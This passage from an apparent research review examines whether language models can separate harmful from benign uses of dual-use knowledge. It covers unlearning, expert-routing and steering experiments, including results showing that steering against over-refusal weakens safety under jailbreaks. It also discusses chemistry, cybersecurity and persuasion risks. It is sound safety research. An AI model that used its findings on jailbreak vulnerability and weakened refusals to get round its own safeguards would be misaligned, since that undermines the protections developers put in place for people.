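| Fine-tuned on both halves | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
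| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Benign half only | 0.56 | – | – | 0.62 |
| Benign half plus refusals | 0.34 | – | – | 0.43 |

RMU had the highest separation of the unlearning methods on three of the four models. But on Llama, its separation was only half that of the model that had never trained on the harmful data. RMU's answers were less helpful (0.52 compared with 0.67) and more harmful (0.21 compared with 0.05), and these differences contributed about equally to the shortfall. Gradient ascent kept harmfulness low on every model, but also made the models nearly useless on benign questions.

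A model can respond differently to two questions only if its internal states differ somewhere. The score of 0.62 therefore counts against the strongest claim of entanglement, because Llama must have had and used states that distinguished many of these pairs. The score doesn't show that a method could have removed the harmful half as cleanly after the model had learned it, because the model trained only on benign answers had not learned that half.

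RMU did not fully undo the harmful fine-tuning either. Its harmfulness scores were at least about twice those of the original models, for example 0.22 against 0.11 on the smallest Qwen. RMU still had higher separation than the original models because its answers to benign questions scored much higher for helpfulness, and much of that improvement came from the fine-tuning on benign answers.

The original Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.26 for helpfulness on benign questions, which seems very low for a capable chat model. The test stopped every answer at 375 tokens, so the original models may have lost points for unfinished answers, while the fine-tuned ones had learned to write about 200 words. Whatever the reason, comparing versions trained on the same benign answers is safer than comparing them with the original model.

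RMU's score rose with model size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 on the three Qwen models, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that larger models keep different uses of a concept further apart. But the original Qwen models' scores also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38, so some of RMU's gain may have nothing to do with unlearning. SimNPO scored 0.41 on both larger models. Kale and Harris didn't train a benign-only version of the largest model, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remained.

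The version trained on refusals beat every unlearning method on both models it was tested on. This favours the view that a model's response to harm is easier to separate than its knowledge. But the comparison isn't fair to unlearning, since refusal training had extra supervision and the test questions came from the training answers. The comparison also tested only behaviour, and the model may well have kept the knowledge.

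How well the two uses of a concept separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. On Llama, the best three were encryption, social engineering and telecommunications for all four methods. Automation was in the top three for three methods on Qwen but in the bottom three for all four on Llama.

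The results for automation suggest that how hard it is to separate a concept's two uses depends partly on how a particular model has learned the concept, since an inherently hard concept should be hard for every model. The agreement between the four methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all start from the same fine-tuned model and any quirk of its training would affect them all. The sample is also small, averaging only 38 pairs per concept.

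Kale and Harris acknowledge the benchmark's limits. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a method could separate the two sets by their style. The concepts exclude inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so the results cover harms like fraud and disinformation but not the catastrophic ones that motivate much of the work on unlearning. The unlearning methods ran with settings not tuned for the task. Kale and Harris also report the number of runs inconsistently, giving three seeds per model in one place and one run per setting in another.

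In the first check of the grading, agreement between the automated judges and the two annotators averaged 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After Kale and Harris rewrote the instructions, agreement rose to 0.72 on a new sample. That is respectable, but small differences between methods could still be grading errors.

The biggest limit for dual-use knowledge is that the two requests in many pairs are for different things. For example, one is for fake news that spreads a conspiracy theory, and its partner is for advice on recognising such news. A good answer to the second needs little of the content requested in the first, so a model can score well on such pairs without separating two uses of the same facts.

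### Matched requests and expert routing

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different parts of a model process the two requests. The models studied, like Sarvam-30B, send each token through a few of many experts. In each layer, a router multiplies the internal state by a matrix and turns the result into a probability for each expert. If harmful and benign uses went to different experts, a developer might be able to restrict some experts and leave the rest alone.

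The researchers rewrote harmful requests to remove the harmful aim while keeping the subject, the type of request and the sentence structure. For example, they changed a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity to one for instructions on getting a legal identity. They measured how much the router's probabilities differed between the two requests in each pair, using a divergence that is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The average was 0.1006 for the matched pairs, 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 for random pairs of benign ones.

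Changing the purpose of a request altered the routing less than half as much as switching to another request of the same kind. This suggests that both uses of a concept go through much the same experts, which is a problem for a safeguard that disables some of them. But the matched requests also share most of their words, often in the same positions, and this alone would make their routing similar. The remaining difference isn't clearly due to purpose either, since stealing an identity and applying for one are different tasks.

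Similar routing also doesn't imply similar states. A router that chooses among 64 experts can respond to at most 64 directions in a state with thousands of dimensions. Two states could differ clearly in every other direction and still go to the same experts. The test by Zhang and colleagues is evidence against separate machinery for harmful uses, but it provides little evidence about whether a probe or a steering method could distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones.

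### Whether steering stays specific

Researchers can test whether the two uses are separate by changing the model's internal states, which is called steering, and observing what else changes. If over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has its own direction in those states, a developer should be able to suppress it without weakening the refusal of harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé tested this with five steering methods on four open models. Their harmless prompts included a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play.

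The researchers checked whether steering preserved the model's general abilities, its refusals of plainly harmful requests, and those refusals under jailbreaks. To give the methods a fair chance, they adapted each one to protect justified refusals. The method with the clearest geometry, partial orthogonalization, computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified refusals. It subtracts from the first direction the part shared with the second, then removes what remains of the first from the model's states.

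The table shows how this method changed each model. The first results column gives the share of difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench that the model answered. The other two are safety scores, where 1 means an automated classifier found no harm in the answers.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
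| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

The two kinds of refusal seem to separate well on ordinary prompts. All four models answered many more harmless prompts, and safety on plain harmful requests barely changed. The other methods gave mostly similar results, but on three of the four models, one of them either barely reduced refusals on OR-Bench or increased them. That method also cut Qwen's general knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33.

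Under jailbreaks, however, safety fell with every method on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods lowered the score from 0.55 by 0.19 to 0.30, which Goyal and Daumé describe as a drop of 35 to 55 per cent. They used 25 jailbreak prompts on each of 100 harmful requests, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual attack. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* also reports a similar loss of robustness for steering that makes models rely on supplied text instead of their own knowledge.

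Goyal and Daumé explain the drop with a two-dimensional plot of the models' states. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer anything in that region will then affect these disguised requests too. A clean separation could still exist in the full space, but none of the five methods they tested found one.

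A direction can therefore look specific when harmful requests are explicit, but stop being specific when someone rewords them. The experiments cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters. Making a prop knife also requires quite different knowledge from making a weapon, so two uses of the same exploit code would probably be harder to separate.

### An experiment that varies only the purpose

To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same model, before and after an intervention, on matched pairs of prompts that differ only in purpose. The request could be identical in both prompts, preceded by a sentence giving the purpose, such as repairing the login page of one's own site or getting into other people's accounts. Both users would need the same facts, so the model couldn't succeed by answering an easier question for the benign one. The sets in OpenSafeIntent, which Uppaal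 and colleagues built to keep subject and detail constant while intent changes, would be a reasonable starting point.

The sentences about purpose would have to vary widely. Some benign ones should mention attackers, and some malicious ones should sound dull. Otherwise, a probe could learn only which words are alarming. The researchers could train the probe on some concepts and test it on others, then compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. They could also place the same answer after both versions of a request and compare the model's internal states at each word of the answer, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with long conversations. If a direction learned from chemistry requests also separated benign from malicious login requests, the separation would be hard to explain by topic or phrasing.

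A probe would show only that the difference is readable, so researchers would then need to intervene by rerouting, unlearning or steering, and grade both answers again. Suppose the original model scores 0.8 for helpfulness on benign uses and 0.6 for harmfulness on malicious ones, a separation of 0.2. If the scores become 0.8 and 0.1, separation rises to 0.7 and the intervention has been selective. If they become 0.3 and 0.1, separation is still 0.2, because helpfulness and harmfulness have both fallen by 0.5. Without the scores from before the intervention, a high separation afterwards might reflect only the model's existing refusal training.

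The competing views predict different results. If harmful output has its own internal process, rerouting trained on some concepts should block malicious uses of others and leave benign uses intact. If the knowledge is inseparable, helpfulness and harmfulness should fall together whatever the method. If only the judgement is separable, researchers should be able to change whether the model refuses without changing its knowledge, as measured by a separate test. Li and Harris saw something like this when a state from a harmful request changed how the model framed its answer but not the task, although they had only one pair. If developers have to train the separation in, it should be weak in the original model and appear after training on such pairs, even for concepts left out of the training.

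## How much of the harm is in the content: chemistry, code and persuasion

How finely a method has to separate harmful from harmless uses of a concept depends on the concept. At one extreme, an answer is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a developer can block it without knowing who asked. Recipes for chemical and biological weapons are close to this extreme. Honest persuasion is close to the other, where the answer contains nothing dangerous to block, however accurate a probe of the model's internal states is. Code is somewhere in between.

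### Chemistry and biology

A complete procedure for making a nerve agent or a pandemic virus is dangerous almost regardless of who reads it. Very few people have a legitimate use for one, and a single misuse could kill thousands. Under the rule that weighs the harm from answering against the benefit lost by refusing, a model should refuse even if nearly everyone who asks is honest.

Li and colleagues divide hazardous chemistry into the stages an attacker would have to get through, from obtaining materials and making a compound to purifying, moving and releasing it. Much of the knowledge involved is ordinary. Anyone planning a release would need to know how readily a substance evaporates or dissolves, but so would anyone writing safety instructions or planning for a spill. Of the 412 chemistry questions in the first release of WMDP, 130 test general knowledge of materials and their properties,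 and only 15 concern avoiding detection. Some of the obstacles are also practical ones that a model's text couldn't remove. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can't rely on the large chemical suppliers and would probably have to work outside a regulated laboratory, where delicate syntheses are much harder.

The WMDP Benchmark used its chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it. The researchers were less certain that the benefit of removal would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They did not estimate either, but their experiments with removing other subjects from Zephyr-7B show how hard the damage is to predict. Removing physics lowered accuracy in mathematics only from 34.6 to 33.5 per cent, though the model had started not far above chance. Removing law lowered accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3 to 32.4 per cent, and the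 overall MMLU score from 58.6 to 50.8. Weapons chemistry shares its reactions and techniques with the chemistry of medicines and pesticides, so removing it may be more like removing law than removing physics.

Unlearning biology and cybersecurity removed little knowledge of hazardous chemistry. Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions fell from 44.2 to 40.5 per cent, and the larger Yi model's fell from 54.4 to 50.2. A developer who wanted to remove that knowledge would have to target it directly and accept any resulting damage to the model.

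Li and colleagues were more confident about biology, where they think some knowledge is mainly useful for attack. Their example is the history of bioweapons programmes. A model could lose this knowledge without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping with countermeasures. But they also included topics, such as the reconstruction of viruses, where they say a person with little skill can find most of the knowledge in routine online sources. Removing that knowledge from a model prevents harm only to the extent that the model would have made it easier to find, understand or apply.

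Li and colleagues also checked directly whether their public questions stand in for more dangerous ones. During development they withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and used them as a private test. Zephyr and Yi scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The researchers conclude that the public set is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. With only 122 questions, a score of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

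The experts judged the withheld questions too sensitive to publish, yet the models answered them about as well as the published ones. The scores therefore don't show where the boundary of dangerous knowledge lies. Each multiple-choice question also tests only one fact, and Li and colleagues concede that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to combine such facts into the steps for making a weapon. Much of the danger in a recipe probably comes from having all the correct steps in order, which favours methods that detect a dangerous answer over methods that delete the facts behind it.

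### Code

To find a flaw in a program, attackers and defenders both read the code, look for input that makes it misbehave, and confirm that the flaw is real. WMDP's cybersecurity questions reflect this overlap. In the first release, 1,090 of the 2,225 questions (49 per cent) ask the model to interpret compiled code, source code or network traffic, which defenders do every day. Only 454 (20 per cent) concern launching an attack or what an attacker does once inside a system.

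The work can be harmful because of its target, the lack of authorisation, or the finished tool it produces. The target and the authorisation are facts about the world, and the code can be identical whatever they are, but a finished tool is text that a model can recognise. Li and colleagues explain that writing an exploit for a valuable target takes great skill and sometimes years, but people with far less skill can use it once somebody has packaged it into a framework. An answer that supplies the last tenth of the work may therefore do more harm than one that supplies the first half.

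Developers' rules combine these tests. Anthropic's usage policy bans users from bypassing security controls or building automated tools to compromise many systems unless they have authorisation. Its ban on creating malware or ransomware does not mention authorisation. The policy exempts research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or has permission to test, or within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic added its rules on attacking computers and networks after a March 2025 report on misuse of its models, and said it would continue to support searching for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent.

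Anthropic's automated safeguards for its Opus and Sonnet models similarly separate content the company treats as harmful in itself from content whose harm depends on who wants it. They block activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and users can't get this block lifted through the ordinary application for verified access. They also block exploitation and the development of offensive tools, but Anthropic can lift that block for verified users because these activities have legitimate defensive uses.

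Even the rule on ransomware depends partly on context. Ransomware can share most of its code with ordinary encryption software, so a classifier has to rely on what surrounds the encryption, such as a demand for payment. Someone who wants only the encryption can leave those other parts out of the request.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The safeguards respond differently to each group, but Anthropic added a "safety margin" that also blocks some low-risk and some benign requests. It accepted more false alarms to be more certain of blocking harmful requests, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its other models.

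As a result, Fable 5 may block a request that another of Anthropic's models would answer, even though the text and the user are the same. This is reasonable if a more capable model gives a more dangerous answer. But a set of requests labelled "harmful" and "harmless" can then go out of date when the next model arrives, and a probe trained on those labels would reproduce the old boundary.

In cybersecurity, internal methods can probably detect the subject of a request and many finished attack tools, but they can't determine whether a penetration tester has a contract.

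### Persuasion

A persuasive message may contain nothing hazardous. An appeal for a children's charity can consist of true statements about what a donation pays for, and a fraudster could use nearly the same words to collect money for a charity that doesn't exist. The harm depends on whether the message is true, how many people receive it, and who they are.

Recent models are very good at this kind of writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, half of these conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group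 chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group raised agreement by, compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI models raised it by.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
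|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching, which let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, made little difference. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a similar speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

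The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent, which suggests that a claim helps to persuade whether or not it is true. A correlation between 13 averages doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but the experiment with the restricted AI also suggests that they did. Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

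In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Still, the AI had a large effect on real behaviour, and the purpose was harmless. The model's instructions were to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. A fraudster could give it the same instructions along with invented facts about an invented charity, and the model might be unable to detect the deception.

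Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation may therefore do little lasting harm, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to such systems, which a probe on a single conversation could not measure.

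Truth looks like the most promising target inside the model, because a model that states something it has learned is false may represent the falsehood internally. But removing only false claims would probably leave most of the model's persuasive power intact, since accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. A model could still mislead people with a long list of carefully selected facts. Limits on length and speed removed the AI's entire advantage without examining or changing its internal states, but they would restrict health campaigns as much as propaganda.

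### Attempts to find persuasion inside a model

Nobody appears to have published a method that suppresses harmful persuasion inside a model without also suppressing benign persuasion. The closest work reads internal states but doesn't change them. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether a persuasion attempt had succeeded, which strategy the persuader used (logic, emotion or credibility), and the listener's personality. They used roughly 100 examples per class, written by GPT-4o, and applied the probes to conversations held by other models or people.

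On artificial conversations, the probe separated successful attempts at persuasion from failed ones perfectly by the second-to-last turn. On real conversations between people about giving to charity, it did best in the middle, where the listener usually decided. One of its mistakes was in a failed attempt, where its estimated probability of success fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose again when the two people wished each other a nice day.

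These probes detect whether the listener was persuaded, not whether the listener was wronged. Someone who donates to a real charity and someone who falls for a fake one would both count as persuaded. The probes also read the states of a model that was only processing the conversation, so they provide no evidence about what a persuasive model computes while it writes.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) provides indirect evidence of what steering could achieve by comparing it with prompting for several kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a prompted Llama model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Steering seems better suited to changing a model's manner than its factual knowledge. However, these tests involved adding behaviour, and removing it may be easier.

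If so, a developer might be able to steer a model away from flattery or emotional pressure, but this probably wouldn't make the model much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders did, and that adjusting for this and other signs of conviction did not reduce the AI's advantage. The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI gave.

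Anthropic's rules on politics have changed in line with the evidence. According to Neowin, the company replaced a blanket ban on political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses. A classifier could enforce the old rule by recognising political content. The new rule allows far more legitimate work, but enforcing it requires knowing whether a message is deceptive and how someone is using it.

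### Who decides what is harmful

Rerouting, unlearning and probes all start from labelled examples. Even *WildSEEK*, which has one of the more explicit published rubrics for dual-use answers, contains two standards. The main definition covers information that someone could act on to cause harm, such as working exploit code or step-by-step instructions for illegal acts. Under the annotators' rubric, incomplete material also fails if it brings a harmful actor closer to the goal, including partial scripts that wouldn't run.

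An unfinished exploit could pass under the definition and fail under the rubric. The choice between them matters little for a question about vaccines but a great deal in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both produce unfinished work. For persuasion, ready-to-use disinformation and scripts for grooming or recruiting people fail under the rubric, while a truthful appeal passes no matter how many people receive it.

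By the rubric, dangerous content is uncommon in everyday use. *WildSEEK* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on real questions about sensitive subjects such as health, money and security. On average, 4.6 per cent of the answers failed the dual-use criterion. An automated judge graded the answers with a recall of 0.75 across all the criteria, so the true rate may be somewhat different. Ordinary users also rarely ask about weapons, so this figure is weak evidence about the most serious risks.

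The table uses Cohen's kappa to compare how well annotators agreed on several kinds of label.

| Label | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| *WildSEEK*: dual-use harm | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| *WildSEEK*: safety for vulnerable users | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| *WildSEEK*: missing disclaimers and referrals | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| *WildSEEK*: assuming that the user is in the US | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Jaipersaud and colleagues: persuasion strategy | 0.33 | – |

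Annotators agreed closely on dual-use harm, where they could look for concrete details in the answer. They agreed less at first on vulnerable users, where they had to imagine who might be reading. This fits the idea that people can label harmful content more reliably than harmful effects. The persuasion figure measures agreement between GPT-4 and one human annotator on strategy, not harm. They often disagreed even about the kind of appeal, which suggests that labels for persuasion would be hard to produce.

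The kappa of 0.82 is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Both annotators helped write *WildSEEK*, and the test set contains only 33 dual-use cases. If about half of those answers failed, a kappa of 0.82 would mean that the annotators gave the same label to about 30 of the 33. A probe that matched one annotator perfectly would then disagree with the other on about three answers. The annotators agreed more after discussion, but other people might still label the cases differently.

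These figures don't show whether a virologist would agree with a biosecurity official, or a penetration tester with a bank. Those are the disagreements that matter for dual-use knowledge, because each group is harmed by a different kind of error. *WildSEEK* leaves open who should decide how to weigh competing values, such as a user's autonomy and the protection of others, but developers answer that question when they choose whose labels to train on.

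### Measuring how much harm lies in the content

Researchers could measure how much of the harm lies in the content by giving specialists the same answer in different contexts. One rater might learn that an exploit was for an authorised test, and another that it was for a break-in. Each would then rate the harm of the exchange. If H is the rating and T the text, the share of the variation that the text accounts for is

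R = Var(E[H | T]) / Var(H)

where E[H | T] is the average rating of a text over all its contexts. R is close to 1 when a text is about equally harmful whoever uses it, and close to 0 when the context decides everything. The table shows invented ratings from 0 to 10 for two texts in each field, each with a hostile and a legitimate use.

| Field | Text A, hostile | Text A, legitimate | Text B, hostile | Text B, legitimate | R |
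|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Code | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Persuasion | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.00 |

In the row for code, the four ratings average 4.5 and have a variance of 10.25. The average ratings for the two texts are 7 and 2. These two averages have a variance of 6.25, which is 0.61 of the total variance.

R is also the largest share of the variance in harm that any prediction from the text alone can explain. The best such prediction is the text's average rating, which explains exactly R. As with identical requests, a probe on the internal states can't do better. If the user has stated a purpose, that statement belongs in T, and raters would have to consider how often such statements are false.

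Nobody has made this measurement. The sample would need to include answers and contexts in roughly the proportions in which they occur, since a sample full of weapon recipes would make any field look as if its harm lay in the content. Several specialists with different interests would have to rate each combination of answer and context, so that disagreement between raters was not mistaken for a difference between contexts. On present evidence, R would probably be high for the most dangerous chemistry and biology, intermediate for code, and low for persuasion, except where the message is plainly false.

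A high R would show only that a method could recognise the harm, not that it could remove it without damaging legitimate uses. The missing experiment for chemistry is to unlearn the hazardous part and then test the model on the daily work of toxicologists and industrial chemists, which Li and colleagues declined to do. For code, specialists could rate an exploit at each stage of its development to see whether the harm rises sharply near the end, as developers assume in their rules. For persuasion, researchers could repeat the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues with an edited and an unedited version of the same model, assigning each at random to argue for true and false claims. If the edit were selective, the edited model would be less persuasive than the unedited one on false claims and equally persuasive on true ones.
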